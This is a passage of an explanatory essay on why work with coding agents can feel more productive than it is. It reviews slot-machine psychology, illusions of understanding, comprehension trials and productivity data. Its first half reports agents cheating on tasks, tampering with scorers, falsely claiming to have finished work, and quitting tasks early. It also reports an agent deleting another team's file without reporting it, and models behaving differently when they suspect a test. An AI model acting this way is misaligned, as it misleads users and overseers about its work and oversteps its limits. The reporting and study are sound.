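Greenblatt's evidence comes mostly from his own work with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and partly from what others have told him. He didn't count how often the problems occurred, though he said roughly that on some kinds of task he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less but was less capable on loosely specified tasks.

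He uses agents in an unusual way, often giving them very hard tasks whose results are difficult to check and running them without a person following along, in a system where one agent plans the work and starts others to carry it out. He expects the problems to be much rarer when someone works closely with an agent on ordinary software. He had more help from Opus 4.6 on the essay than he usually has with his writing, which he calls "somewhat ironic", so he evidently found the model useful for at least one writing task.

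Other people have seen similar behaviour in more ordinary sessions, such as when the agent wrongly reported removing every regular expression. A reader replying to Greenblatt's essay mentioned AI Village, a project in which agents marked the tasks in a hacking challenge as completed instead of doing them.

Broader testing from the same period by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, also supports him. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found that on tasks where an agent can't improve its result step by step against a clear measure, agents made critical errors, talked themselves into doing easier versions of the task, and overstated what they had achieved. On tasks requiring eight hours or more, at least 16% of the successful runs involved cheating and would have been wrongly counted as real successes without a check for it.

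Users have made many complaints about agents, but it is hard to estimate from them how often agents misbehave. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports of misbehavior from public posts and bug trackers. An AI sorted them by type, labeling 6% as reward hacking and 43% as "overeagerness", where an agent does more than it should to get a task done. The collection has no separate count of false claims to have finished. People also notice a deleted file sooner than a missing feature, and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions there were for each complaint.

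### Cheating rates in late 2026

The models have changed a lot since April. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a measure of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of cheating by agents, with scenarios set in 11 simulated environments. Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a file of about 9 gigabytes that another team was still using, and finished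 without filing a report.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

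The figures for the two Claude models and Grok are from InternetUA. In 100 tasks like Gray Swan's, a user could expect about one case of cheating from GPT-6.2 Astra, four from Fable 5.2 and 63 from Gemini 3.8 Flash. A user's experience of coding agents may therefore depend heavily on which model they use, and people who use different models could disagree about whether agents cheat and both be right about their own model.

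The rate also depends on the task and the instructions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. When told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before seeing what any other agent had done. That instruction is close to an invitation to cheat, but users give similar ones whenever they ask an agent to get the tests to pass.

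Cheating is hard to count. Researchers usually rely on people or other AIs to spot it, and both can miss it, as Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. Efroni instead plants a known shortcut in each task, so that a program can detect whether the agent used it. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its AI monitor may have missed some cases.

Even an accurate cheating rate wouldn't measure how often agents oversell their work. In the async refactor, Opus 4.5 did half the work and overstated what it had done, but it didn't tamper with the tests or break into anything. A benchmark could easily record that run as a failed attempt with no cheating, even though the user would believe the project had moved forward.

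The closest measure of false success is how agents behave on tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, where they should report failure. Greenblatt cites such a test from the system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model cheated on about 20% of the impossible tasks even when clearly told not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models. In the same system card, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin.

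Greenblatt had noticed this kind of mismatch before, when Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 behaved worse than their system cards had led him to expect. He puts this down partly to his unusual use of the models and partly to Anthropic improving the things it measures, and he suspects commercial incentives may also play a part.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" because of recent incidents in cyber-security tests. That rating covers only catastrophic harm, and a model could pose very little risk of it while regularly claiming to have finished work that it hadn't.

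In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that testers found the new models communicated more clearly than their predecessors. Clearer writing doesn't show that the reports are more complete. In the invented example above, the report that leaves out the Spanish failure is the easier one to read.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a check in which Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5, the readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If models behave better when they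 suspect a test, low cheating rates in a laboratory would understate how often users encounter cheating.

It is also less certain now that a model will admit to cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. Greenblatt's questions were easier to answer honestly because he mostly asked whether the agent had finished something, which is a matter of fact. A model can admit to taking a shortcut and still maintain that the shortcut was fine.

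### Greenblatt's forecast

Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that within a year, by April 2027, the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced, or would at least no longer be among the main obstacles to getting useful work from AI. He put the chance that it would be virtually gone by then at about 45%.

The best models' low rates in December 2026 are in line with the direction he expected, but they can't show whether his forecast was right. His forecast was about tasks as difficult for future models as his were for Opus 4.6, with as much autonomy and as little checking. A task that was hard for Opus 4.6 may be routine for Fable 5.2, so a model can do better on the same test without behaving any better on tasks that are hard for it. Gray Swan's scenarios are ordinary tasks, and low rates on them may not hold on difficult ones, since cheating rose on the harder versions in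 *Reward Hacking Benchmark*.

The behaviours in the forecast may also improve at different speeds. Greenblatt was fairly confident that agents would stop abandoning tasks for no good reason, but much less sure that they would stop overselling their work. If agents stop quitting early but still oversell, users could find the remaining problem harder to notice. Someone will eventually run into the gap left by an agent that quits halfway, but an agent that does everything on the list and exaggerates how well it went may leave nothing obviously missing.

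He thought similar problems were very likely to persist where human experts often disagree and checking the work is almost as hard as doing it. Companies have a strong reason to fix agents that fail to finish ordinary software, because customers notice. They have less reason, and fewer ways, to fix agents that make unconvincing arguments or choose poor research questions. Benchmarks for such work are also difficult to build, because the people running them would have to agree on what a good answer looks like.

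## The view that the feeling arises in the user

On this view, a user could overrate a session even if the agent's report of its work was completely accurate. Ronacher, for instance, couldn't have learned from any report on the code that he wouldn't want some of his tools.

Thomas (2026), in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, argues for this view by comparing coding agents to slot machines. Vibe coding means accepting an agent's code because it seems to work, without reading or understanding it. Thomas works at an AI company that uses AI every day, and she criticizes this habit rather than AI in general.

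### Flow and losses disguised as wins

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi used the word "flow" for complete, energised absorption in a task. Flow depends on a match between a person's skills and the challenge, and on "clear clues as to how well one is performing". A programmer hunting for a bug by hand can have both, because the problem is hard but manageable and each run of the program supports the latest theory or rules it out.

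Gamblers can become just as absorbed without either condition. Roulette players, for example, develop elaborate systems for predicting the wheel, although no skill can do so. Gambling researchers call this state dark flow. In 2014, Csikszentmihalyi himself described "junk flow", which may start as flow but becomes an addiction to something superficial.

Modern slot machines encourage this absorption with an outcome called a loss disguised as a win. Suppose a player bets one cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back. The player has lost five cents, but the machine plays much the same sounds and animations as it does for a real win. An old single-line machine has no such outcome and goes quiet whenever the player loses.

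Thomas thinks Ronacher's experience resembles a loss disguised as a win. She suggests that the amount of new code, and signs that the agent is working hard, can have the same effect as a slot machine's sounds.

| Slot machine | Prompting session |
|---|---|
| The player bets 20 cents | The user spends 20 minutes writing a prompt, waiting and checking |
| The machine pays back 15 cents | The agent's code saves the user 15 minutes |
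| The machine plays winning sounds | The agent ticks off its tasks, and hundreds of new lines appear |
| The player has lost 5 cents but reacts as if to a win | The user has lost 5 minutes but feels further ahead |

Thomas also argues that vibe coding gives people a false sense of control. The agent often offers several ways to proceed, and choosing one feels like directing the project. But the options may be quite different from those the programmer would have come up with alone.

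She slightly overstates her case when she says that vibe coding gives no clear clues about performance. In *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) analysed about eight and a half hours of video of programmers talking through their sessions. The programmers judged the code by scanning it quickly and running the application, which gave immediate feedback on anything visible. One, who wanted an animated diagram, expected complete success but was satisfied with getting "80% of the way".

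By running the application, a user learns much less about how the code is structured than about what it does, as Maganti found with his demo. So the feedback on a vibe-coded project is often clear but incomplete, and it tends to cover the parts that agents finish first.

### Experiments with slot machine players

The gambling research behind Thomas's comparison gives fairly strong evidence of how people react to a disguised loss. In *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play*, Dixon, Stange and colleagues (2017) analysed results from 136 of the regular players they had recruited in the lobby of an Ontario casino. Each person played 250 spins of a 20-line game and 250 of a single-line game on a simulator inside a real slot machine cabinet. Every spin cost 20 cents, and both games paid back 92.4% of the money bet, so a player lost about $3.80 on each game.

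The games differed in how they spread out payouts. The 20-line game had 33 real wins and 49 disguised losses, so it played winning sounds on 82 spins. The single-line game had only 13 wins, which were larger on average. Players press the spin button harder when they are excited, so a hidden sensor measured how hard they pressed it to start the next spin.

Players pressed harder after a disguised loss than after an ordinary one, and about as hard as after a small win. About 76% preferred the 20-line game, although it cost them just as much. They also reported enjoying it more.

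In an earlier experiment that Dixon and colleagues describe, researchers compared players' reactions to the same two-cent payment, which was a real win for someone who had bet one cent but a loss of 18 cents for someone who had bet 20. In both cases, players paused for about the same time before the next spin, and for longer than after a full loss.

The machine in these games displays the correct payment, and a player can easily subtract it from the bet. This supports the idea that accurate reports wouldn't be enough to prevent a feeling of progress. If people react to a celebrated loss of 18 cents as they would to a win, they might also feel progress on seeing ten ticked subtasks, without working out what they were worth.

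Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, replaced the winning sounds after disguised losses with negative ones, and players then responded to these outcomes more as they did to losses. A coding agent's closing message might have a similar effect on its user if it began with what was missing, but this experiment doesn't test that.

The evidence on absorption is weaker. Dixon and colleagues found that people with more serious gambling problems reported more dark flow, and that the link was stronger in the 20-line game. This correlation could arise because people who are easily absorbed are more likely to develop a gambling problem. *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect* reports average flow scores of 1.42 for multiline play and 1.32 for single-line play, a small difference. Disguised losses seem to change how people feel about a single result more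 than how absorbed they become.

### Where a coding session differs from a slot machine

An agent's results vary unpredictably, and the user can always try again. *Toxic Flow*, a blog post that collects developers' accounts, quotes Kent Beck, who created the software development method Extreme Programming, as saying that clicking the run button is "exactly like a slot machine". The post also quotes a user of the forum Hacker News who compares running a prompt after a long planning session to opening a lootbox, a random prize in a video game. Maganti, too, stayed up late to keep prompting.

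Developers read each other's posts, and a slot machine is an obvious comparison for any unpredictable reward. The blog post therefore probably gives too much weight to the number of people who it says came up with the gambling comparison independently. The accounts are good evidence that experienced people can find agents hard to stop using, but not that those people produce little, since Maganti ended up with a tool he could release. By contrast, Jasmine Sun, who according to the post spent every day of one week talking to Claude Code, found that it made her less productive at work.

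The biggest difference from gambling is that a coding session has no fixed rate of return. A slot machine player can't raise the long-run return above 92.4% by choosing better spins, but someone using an agent can get better results by choosing suitable tasks, describing them better, or switching to a better model. The code may also stay useful for years.

Suppose a user makes ten attempts that take 20 minutes each. Eight of them save only 15 minutes each, so they are disguised losses, but the other two save two hours each. The user has spent 200 minutes to save 360, so the session was well worth it even though most of the attempts were losses. If those two had also saved only 15 minutes each, the user would have spent 200 minutes to save 150, and the session might have felt much the same for most of that time.

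This also means that a loss is harder to recognise with a coding agent than with a slot machine, because users can't just subtract what they put in from what they got out. A slot machine's payout is fixed when the spin ends, whereas code can gain or lose value after it's written. Maganti's January code was worth less once he had read it, and a small tool can turn out to be worth more than expected if a colleague starts using it.

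Thomas adds that companies engineer both slot machines and coding agents for their psychological effect, because they train language models to give answers that people like. That accurately describes part of the training, which can encourage flattery. But a slot machine's owner earns exactly what the players lose, while a company that sells a coding agent can also keep its customers by making the agent's code work.

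It isn't clear that developers usually become absorbed when they work with agents. *Good Vibrations?* (2025), a study of how vibe coders describe their work, found many references to flow and joy. But *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), which measured developers' brain activity with scalp electrodes (EEG), found that developers had a higher mental load and less interest in the work with an agent than with AI that doesn't act on its own. The paper explains the lower interest partly by citing earlier research in which people's brains responded less to rewards that didn't depend on their own choices.

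People who write about vibe coding are probably those who enjoy it, so both findings could be right. But the EEG results count against a simple version of Thomas's argument, in which delegating to an agent is effortless and absorbing. They fit better with another account in *Toxic Flow*, from a user who felt as tired after four hours of vibe coding as after a full day of coding by hand. A tired user may feel that a lot has happened, but effort is a poor measure of progress when much of it goes into keeping up with the agent.

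### Why an explanation can feel clearer than it is

People tend to think they can explain how something works in more detail than they can. This finding, called the illusion of explanatory depth, is more relevant to the false clarity that AMCAM described than gambling research, which explains little of it.

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil first demonstrated the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then used it to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation of how the item worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They then rated their understanding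 again.

People rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. The usual explanation is that people understand roughly how something works and mistake this for knowing the details.

An agent's plan gives the user this sort of general picture. A plan for a flashcard app might say that a CRDT will merge changes made on different devices. AMCAM could follow that sentence easily and still not know what should happen when one device deletes a card that another has just edited. The illusion of explanatory depth predicts that AMCAM would feel fairly confident after reading the plan, and much less confident after trying to explain in writing how the app should handle that case.

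Storey did something similar when she asked her students to describe their product's architecture. They had used the product for weeks, which may have made the problem worse. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result, and someone who vibe-codes an app gets a lot of practice operating it.

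*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay, suggests that people partly believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. They may also assume that an answer is deep because they trust its source. If so, a user might feel familiar with a whole project just because they can ask the agent about any file at any time. This plausibly extends earlier work on internet searches, but the essay doesn't test it on programmers.

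The style of an explanation also matters. In psychology, "processing fluency" means how easy or difficult a mental task feels. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which people who found material harder to process studied it for longer and expected to remember less of it. They did remember less, so ease is often a reasonable guide to learning.

Ease of reading is a worse guide to understanding with an agent's summary, because the headings, short sentences and bullet points make the text easy to read whether or not the reader understands the project. Research on teaching videos partly supports this worry. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) reviews evidence that animations can give people, especially weaker learners, an illusion of understanding, though it notes that later work found the design of the material wasn't the only cause. The subjects of these studies were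 taking lessons and trying to learn, while a user who skims an agent's closing message may only want to know whether to carry on.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people looked at charts meant to explain how an AI system had reached its decisions. When a language model added a written explanation, people's average rating of their own understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96, and their trust in the system also rose. These ratings measure how well people felt they understood, though the explanations may also have taught them something.

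*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) looked at when explanations lead people to accept a wrong answer. The effect depended on how much the person already knew.

- People who could solve the problem themselves did very well with a summary of the model's reasoning.
- People who knew a little but weren't confident did worse with that summary than with any other kind of explanation. They did best when they saw reasons both for and against the answer.
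- People who had no idea how to solve the problem did better with an explanation of any kind than with the answer alone.

The middle group resembles people designing software in a field they half know, which is a common reason to ask an agent for help. These users know enough to follow the agent's tidy, one-sided summary of its reasoning, but not enough to find the mistake. A list of reasons the design could fail might help them more. However, the problems in this experiment had right answers, which questions about architecture often don't have.

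### Watching the agent work

*The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) found that people value a service more when they can watch it working, even if the result is the same.

In one experiment, 266 people searched for a flight on a simulated travel website. Some waited for up to a minute with only a progress bar, and others also saw which airlines' sites the search had reached and the fares it was finding. Everyone got the same flights. People who watched the search rated the service 5.36 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar.

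In a second experiment, people tried two sites, one that gave results instantly and one that made them wait, and then chose between them. When the slower site showed its work, 62% chose it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% chose it after 30 seconds and 23% after 60.

Buell and Norton then tested whether people were responding only to information about how much work the service had done. They showed some people a list of about 100 sites before a 30-second wait with no further details. These people guessed that the service had searched 53 sites on average, while those who had watched the search guessed 28. But the people who saw the list rated the service lower, at 4.49 against 5.13. Watching the search seemed to make people feel that the service had made an effort for them, which made them grateful and more positive about it.

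For coding agents, this predicts that a user who watches file names and commands go by will think better of the result than one who gets the same code after a silent wait. A long list of completed tasks at the end should have less effect than watching the tasks happen. It also suggests that the user's opinion may depend little on how much work the agent did. In another of the experiments, searching 36 sites instead of 3 made no significant difference to the ratings overall.

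The effect reversed when the result was obviously poor. Buell and Norton built a simulated dating site and varied the attractiveness of the person in the photograph. After a 15-second wait and an unattractive match, people who had watched the search rated the service at 2.47, compared with 3.23 for those who had seen only a progress bar. Visible effort therefore shouldn't make users like code that crashes as soon as they run it. It could still improve their opinion of code that runs well but is poorly structured, because they can't see that fault at a glance.

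All of this is an inference from studies of travel and dating sites. The waits in those studies lasted a minute at most, while an agent may work for hours, and a user who leaves it running overnight doesn't watch it. Buell and Norton also asked people to value a service, not to judge how far their own project had advanced.

### What programmers understood after using AI

Researchers have started to test programmers' understanding directly, and the results only partly support the idea of an illusion. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial from Anthropic with 52 people, mostly professional or freelance developers. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution. Afterwards, everyone took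 a quiz on Trio without AI.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. People without AI made a median of three errors, compared with one for people with AI, and Shen and Tamkin think fixing those errors helped them learn.

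The results within the AI group varied a lot with how people used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
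| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway. But in this trial, the people who asked for explanations scored high on the questions, which is some evidence against the view that AI explanations produce only a feeling of understanding.

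The participants' opinions of their own learning fit this view even less well. Both groups enjoyed the task, but those who had used AI reported learning less than the others did, and they had in fact learned less. Some wrote that they had felt "lazy" or still had a lot of gaps in their understanding.

However, participants rated their learning after taking the quiz. In Rozenblit and Keil's experiment, people rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain something. The quiz may have had the same effect, so the ratings can't show how well people thought they understood Trio when they finished coding.

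The trial also tested a chat assistant rather than an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because they require even less of the user. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people building with a coding agent to people building with a chatbot. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that the participants were 54 students who built a website, and that those with the agent scored substantially lower on questions about what their code contained and what it was for. They were no worse at extending the code in the next task, though.

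These students, too, seem to have had some idea of how little they knew. The agent users generally rated their understanding lower than the chatbot users did, and students who rated their understanding higher tended to score higher. This is the best evidence so far against the view that agents give users a pure illusion of understanding. It doesn't rule out overconfidence, because if every student had overestimated their score by the same amount, the ratings would still have matched the order of the scores.

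In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to work on existing code didn't improve people's understanding of that code. The participant with the best result passed all 13 tests but scored 5 out of 13 on comprehension, and said Copilot had helped with understanding "just a little bit, not much". This person finished the task and had an accurate idea of what they had missed.

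Research of this kind is new. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* cites a survey of 95 earlier experiments on understanding code, none of which measured how well people understood code they had written. The paper describes an experiment in which each developer works both with and without AI. To test for an illusion of understanding, researchers would also need to ask agent users to rate how well they understand their code as soon as they finish, then have them explain it and rate their understanding again. If agents add to the illusion, agent users' ratings should fall further than those of people who wrote the code by hand.

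Even that wouldn't fully test AMCAM's complaint, which was about clarity on the problem rather than on the code. A developer may know they haven't read the agent's code but still believe its plan has settled what to build. For a flashcard app, researchers could ask people before and after a planning session with an agent to predict which of two schedules would help learners remember more, and to say how sure they were. If their confidence rose but their predictions got no better, the session would have given them only a feeling of clarity.

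## The view that the work is real but low in value or held up by people

A week with a coding agent can disappoint even if the agent reports everything accurately and the user understands all the code. The tasks it finished may have mattered little, or the code may still be waiting for someone to review it. On this view, users are right that a lot of work got done but wrong to assume that it must therefore be worth a lot.

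A LessWrong user reported that Claude Code often did small tasks in a minute or two that would have taken the user 30 to 60 minutes, but the user couldn't see a similar speed-up in their work as a whole. The user suspected the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal because they made coal worth using for more purposes. When every idea took substantial time, the user did only the core work. Claude Code made small ideas feel quick to try, so the user tried many more.

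These ideas took more time and effort than they seemed to. Some needed several attempts, and the user still had to review the result. Each one also made the system more complicated, so more could go wrong and later work was harder for the agent. The user also lost time switching between tasks.

### Small tasks that add up to little

Collinsworth (2026), a developer with more than ten years' experience, describes the same problem more fully in *LLMs and performative productivity*. He reports that when he began using agents every day, he fixed a lot of bugs, wrote more tests, added features to several apps, started new projects in record time, and finished a difficult upgrade he had put off for years, and that it felt fantastic.

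When he later looked at the results, he found that nobody was using the new features, he had soon abandoned the new projects, and most of the updates made little or no difference to users. He had mainly completed old to-dos, most of which he had left undone "because they never mattered that much in the first place".

The items left on an old to-do list tend to be less useful, since the owner has usually done the important ones already. But the owner may still think of each remaining item as an afternoon's work, so if an agent clears the list in a day, that day can feel like several weeks of progress.

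Suppose a developer normally finishes five core tasks in a 40-hour week. An agent cuts each one from eight hours to seven. The developer spends the five hours saved on ten side tasks, which take half an hour each with the agent and would have taken four hours each by hand. A core task is worth 10 points and a side task half a point.

| | Week without an agent | Week with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks finished | 5 | 5 |
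| Side tasks finished | 0 | 10 |
| Hours worked | 40 | 40 |
| Hours the same work would take by hand | 40 | 80 |
| Value of the core tasks | 50 | 50 |
| Value of the side tasks | 0 | 5 |
| Total value | 50 | 55 |

The developer has done in one week what used to take two, so the work feels twice as fast, but the total value has risen by only 10%.

The side tasks were a sensible use of the time if the developer had nothing more important to do. By hand, a side task would have earned an eighth of a point per hour, which is why the developer never did any. With the agent, it earns one point per hour, compared with about 1.4 for a core task. If a sixth core task was available, spending the same five hours on it would have earned about 7 points instead of 5.

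The result changes if the side tasks need attention later. Suppose each one takes another half hour of fixing and updating the following week, and that time comes out of core work. The developer then gains 5 points but loses about 7, and would have been better off without the agent. In this example, the benefit disappears once each side task needs more than 21 minutes of later attention.

Collinsworth considers this drawback important, and he thinks it exists even when the code is excellent. He also learned almost nothing from the side projects he built with an agent, whereas he had at least gained some new skills from the ones he built by hand and then abandoned.

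He suspects that people also take longer to give up on a project when code is easy to produce. Someone building an app by hand might stop before writing the login system, wonder whether the idea deserves that much effort, and drop it. With an agent, the login system takes so little effort that they carry on. They may spend about the same time and end up with a failed app that is much more complete.

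Companies used to have a similar check, because engineers' time was expensive and product managers had to turn down many requests. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, quotes Harjot Gill, chief executive of CodeRabbit, as saying "That gate is gone". Gill argues that anyone can now go from an idea to code, so review is the only gate left. CodeRabbit sells AI code review, so Gill has an interest in this conclusion, but it fits what the LessWrong user and Collinsworth describe in their own work.

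Neither of them counted anything. Collinsworth is also a strong critic of AI on other grounds, which may affect which tasks he remembers as pointless. He still thinks agents can be "massively useful" to people who use them carefully. Their accounts make it plausible that easy tasks take up more of developers' time, but we would need a record of what developers chose to do, and what each task was worth, to know how often this happens.

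### From commits to releases

Larger studies have measured how much of the extra code becomes finished software. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for hosting software projects. They combined public records of the developers' work with Microsoft's data on which of GitHub's AI tools each developer used.

They compared three kinds of tool. Autocomplete, which became widely available in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. The other two are agents. One works alongside the developer, who watches and approves its changes. Most people use Claude Code this way. The other works alone and submits a pull request.

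People often adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, so comparing their work before and after would exaggerate the tool's effect. To allow for this, the researchers paired each adopter with a developer who had never adopted the tool, had a similar record over the previous 12 weeks, and had submitted a pull request on the matching date. They used the second developer's figures from one year earlier, because by 2025 many people who appeared not to use AI may have been using it privately.

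The table gives the average increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

Demirer and colleagues add up each row to get their headline figures of about 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. These totals assume that the effects of the three tools add together, but nobody observed one group of developers adopting all three. The autocomplete figures come from people who started in 2022, while the others come from 2025. The total for releases leaves out agents that work alone, because they can't issue releases.

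The middle column gives a fairer comparison. Developers who started working alongside an agent made about twice as many commits but issued only a fifth more releases. The release figure comes from a much smaller group, though, because it includes only developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before they adopted the tool.

The figure for projects counts how many different projects a developer contributed to in a week, so it can rise without any of them making progress. Someone who starts three apps and abandons them all, as Collinsworth did with his new projects, would raise the figure.

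These figures average each developer's percentage change, so they give a lot of weight to developers who started with very little output. For example, if one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. Among developers working alongside an agent, commits rose by 217% for the least active quarter and by 62% for the most active quarter.

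The drop from lines to commits may partly be because agents tend to write more lines than a person would for the same job. This tendency can't explain the drop from commits to releases. The average number of lines per commit didn't fall, so that second drop doesn't seem to come from developers splitting their work into smaller commits.

### New apps and their users

Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores to find out whether people used the extra software. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 in mid-2026. Google's Play Store had been receiving fewer new apps each year, but the number stopped falling in 2025 and then partly recovered.

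The researchers then added up how much use each month's new apps got in their first three months, measured by ratings on Apple's store and downloads on the other two. The total didn't rise on any of the three. On Apple's store, the share of new apps that got fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from about 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps can't have helped people much by suiting their tastes better, since so many of the apps found no audience. That conclusion is a little too strong, because more new apps may be finding a small audience than before, even though most of the additional ones aren't. If the number of new apps doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 a month and the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings still rises from 10,500 to 14,000.

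They give two possible reasons for the flat total. The additional apps may be worse, perhaps because developers no longer need much confidence in an idea before building it. People also have limited attention, so a good app can go unnoticed among 100,000 others. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but in either case the developer has finished and published an app that is hardly used.

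App stores also leave out software that people build only for themselves or their employer. A developer who writes a small program to sort their receipts and uses it every week has gained something that doesn't appear in any of these figures.

### Longer waits for review

Many developers work in companies, where a task usually has to go through other people. Chen and Stratton (2026) studied this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' activity. The August version covers about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

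The firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared the change in output at firms that had adopted a tool with the change at firms that hadn't yet. This works only if both groups would have developed similarly without the tool. Chen and Stratton think they would have, because security checks and legal approval take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with how fast the firm is growing.

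After a firm adopted agents, its developers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues. An issue is a task in a company's tracking system, and a team resolves it once the code is in use. Neither the number of resolved issues nor the number of completed features and projects rose significantly, and the estimate for resolved issues was precise enough to rule out a gain of more than 12%.

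Teams could have made real progress despite the flat count if they had started taking on bigger tasks. Chen and Stratton checked this by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average predicted time didn't change.

Code review seems to have offset much of the gain. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

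Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports newer results from the 14 November version of the paper, which covers 655 firms through August 2026. In this version, lines of code rise by 44%, pull requests by 36% and resolved issues by 13.7%, though the increase in resolved issues is of borderline statistical significance. The time between submitting a pull request and its approval rises by 56%.

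The new estimate for finished work is higher than the 12% upper limit in the August version. The firms may have become better at using agents, or the agents may have improved in those five months. The sample also changed, which could explain some of the difference. The claim that agents leave a company's finished work unchanged is therefore no longer safe, but the gain in finished work is still less than a third of the gain in code.

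The November version also estimates that time spent on coding fell by 23% and time spent on review rose by 43%. Companies can't easily fix the delay by hiring, as Woodruff points out, because reviewers already knew the code in 83% of reviews, and a new employee needs time to learn it.

The delay isn't necessarily waste. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, possibly because reviewers caught faults that would otherwise have reached customers. A pull request that a reviewer rightly sends back was less complete than it seemed.

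Colleagues have to do the extra reviewing, and they may be opening more pull requests themselves. Everyone on a team can therefore feel faster while their work piles up in each other's review queues.

Kerner describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit sponsored the survey, so the exact share deserves some caution.

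### How a bottleneck limits the gain

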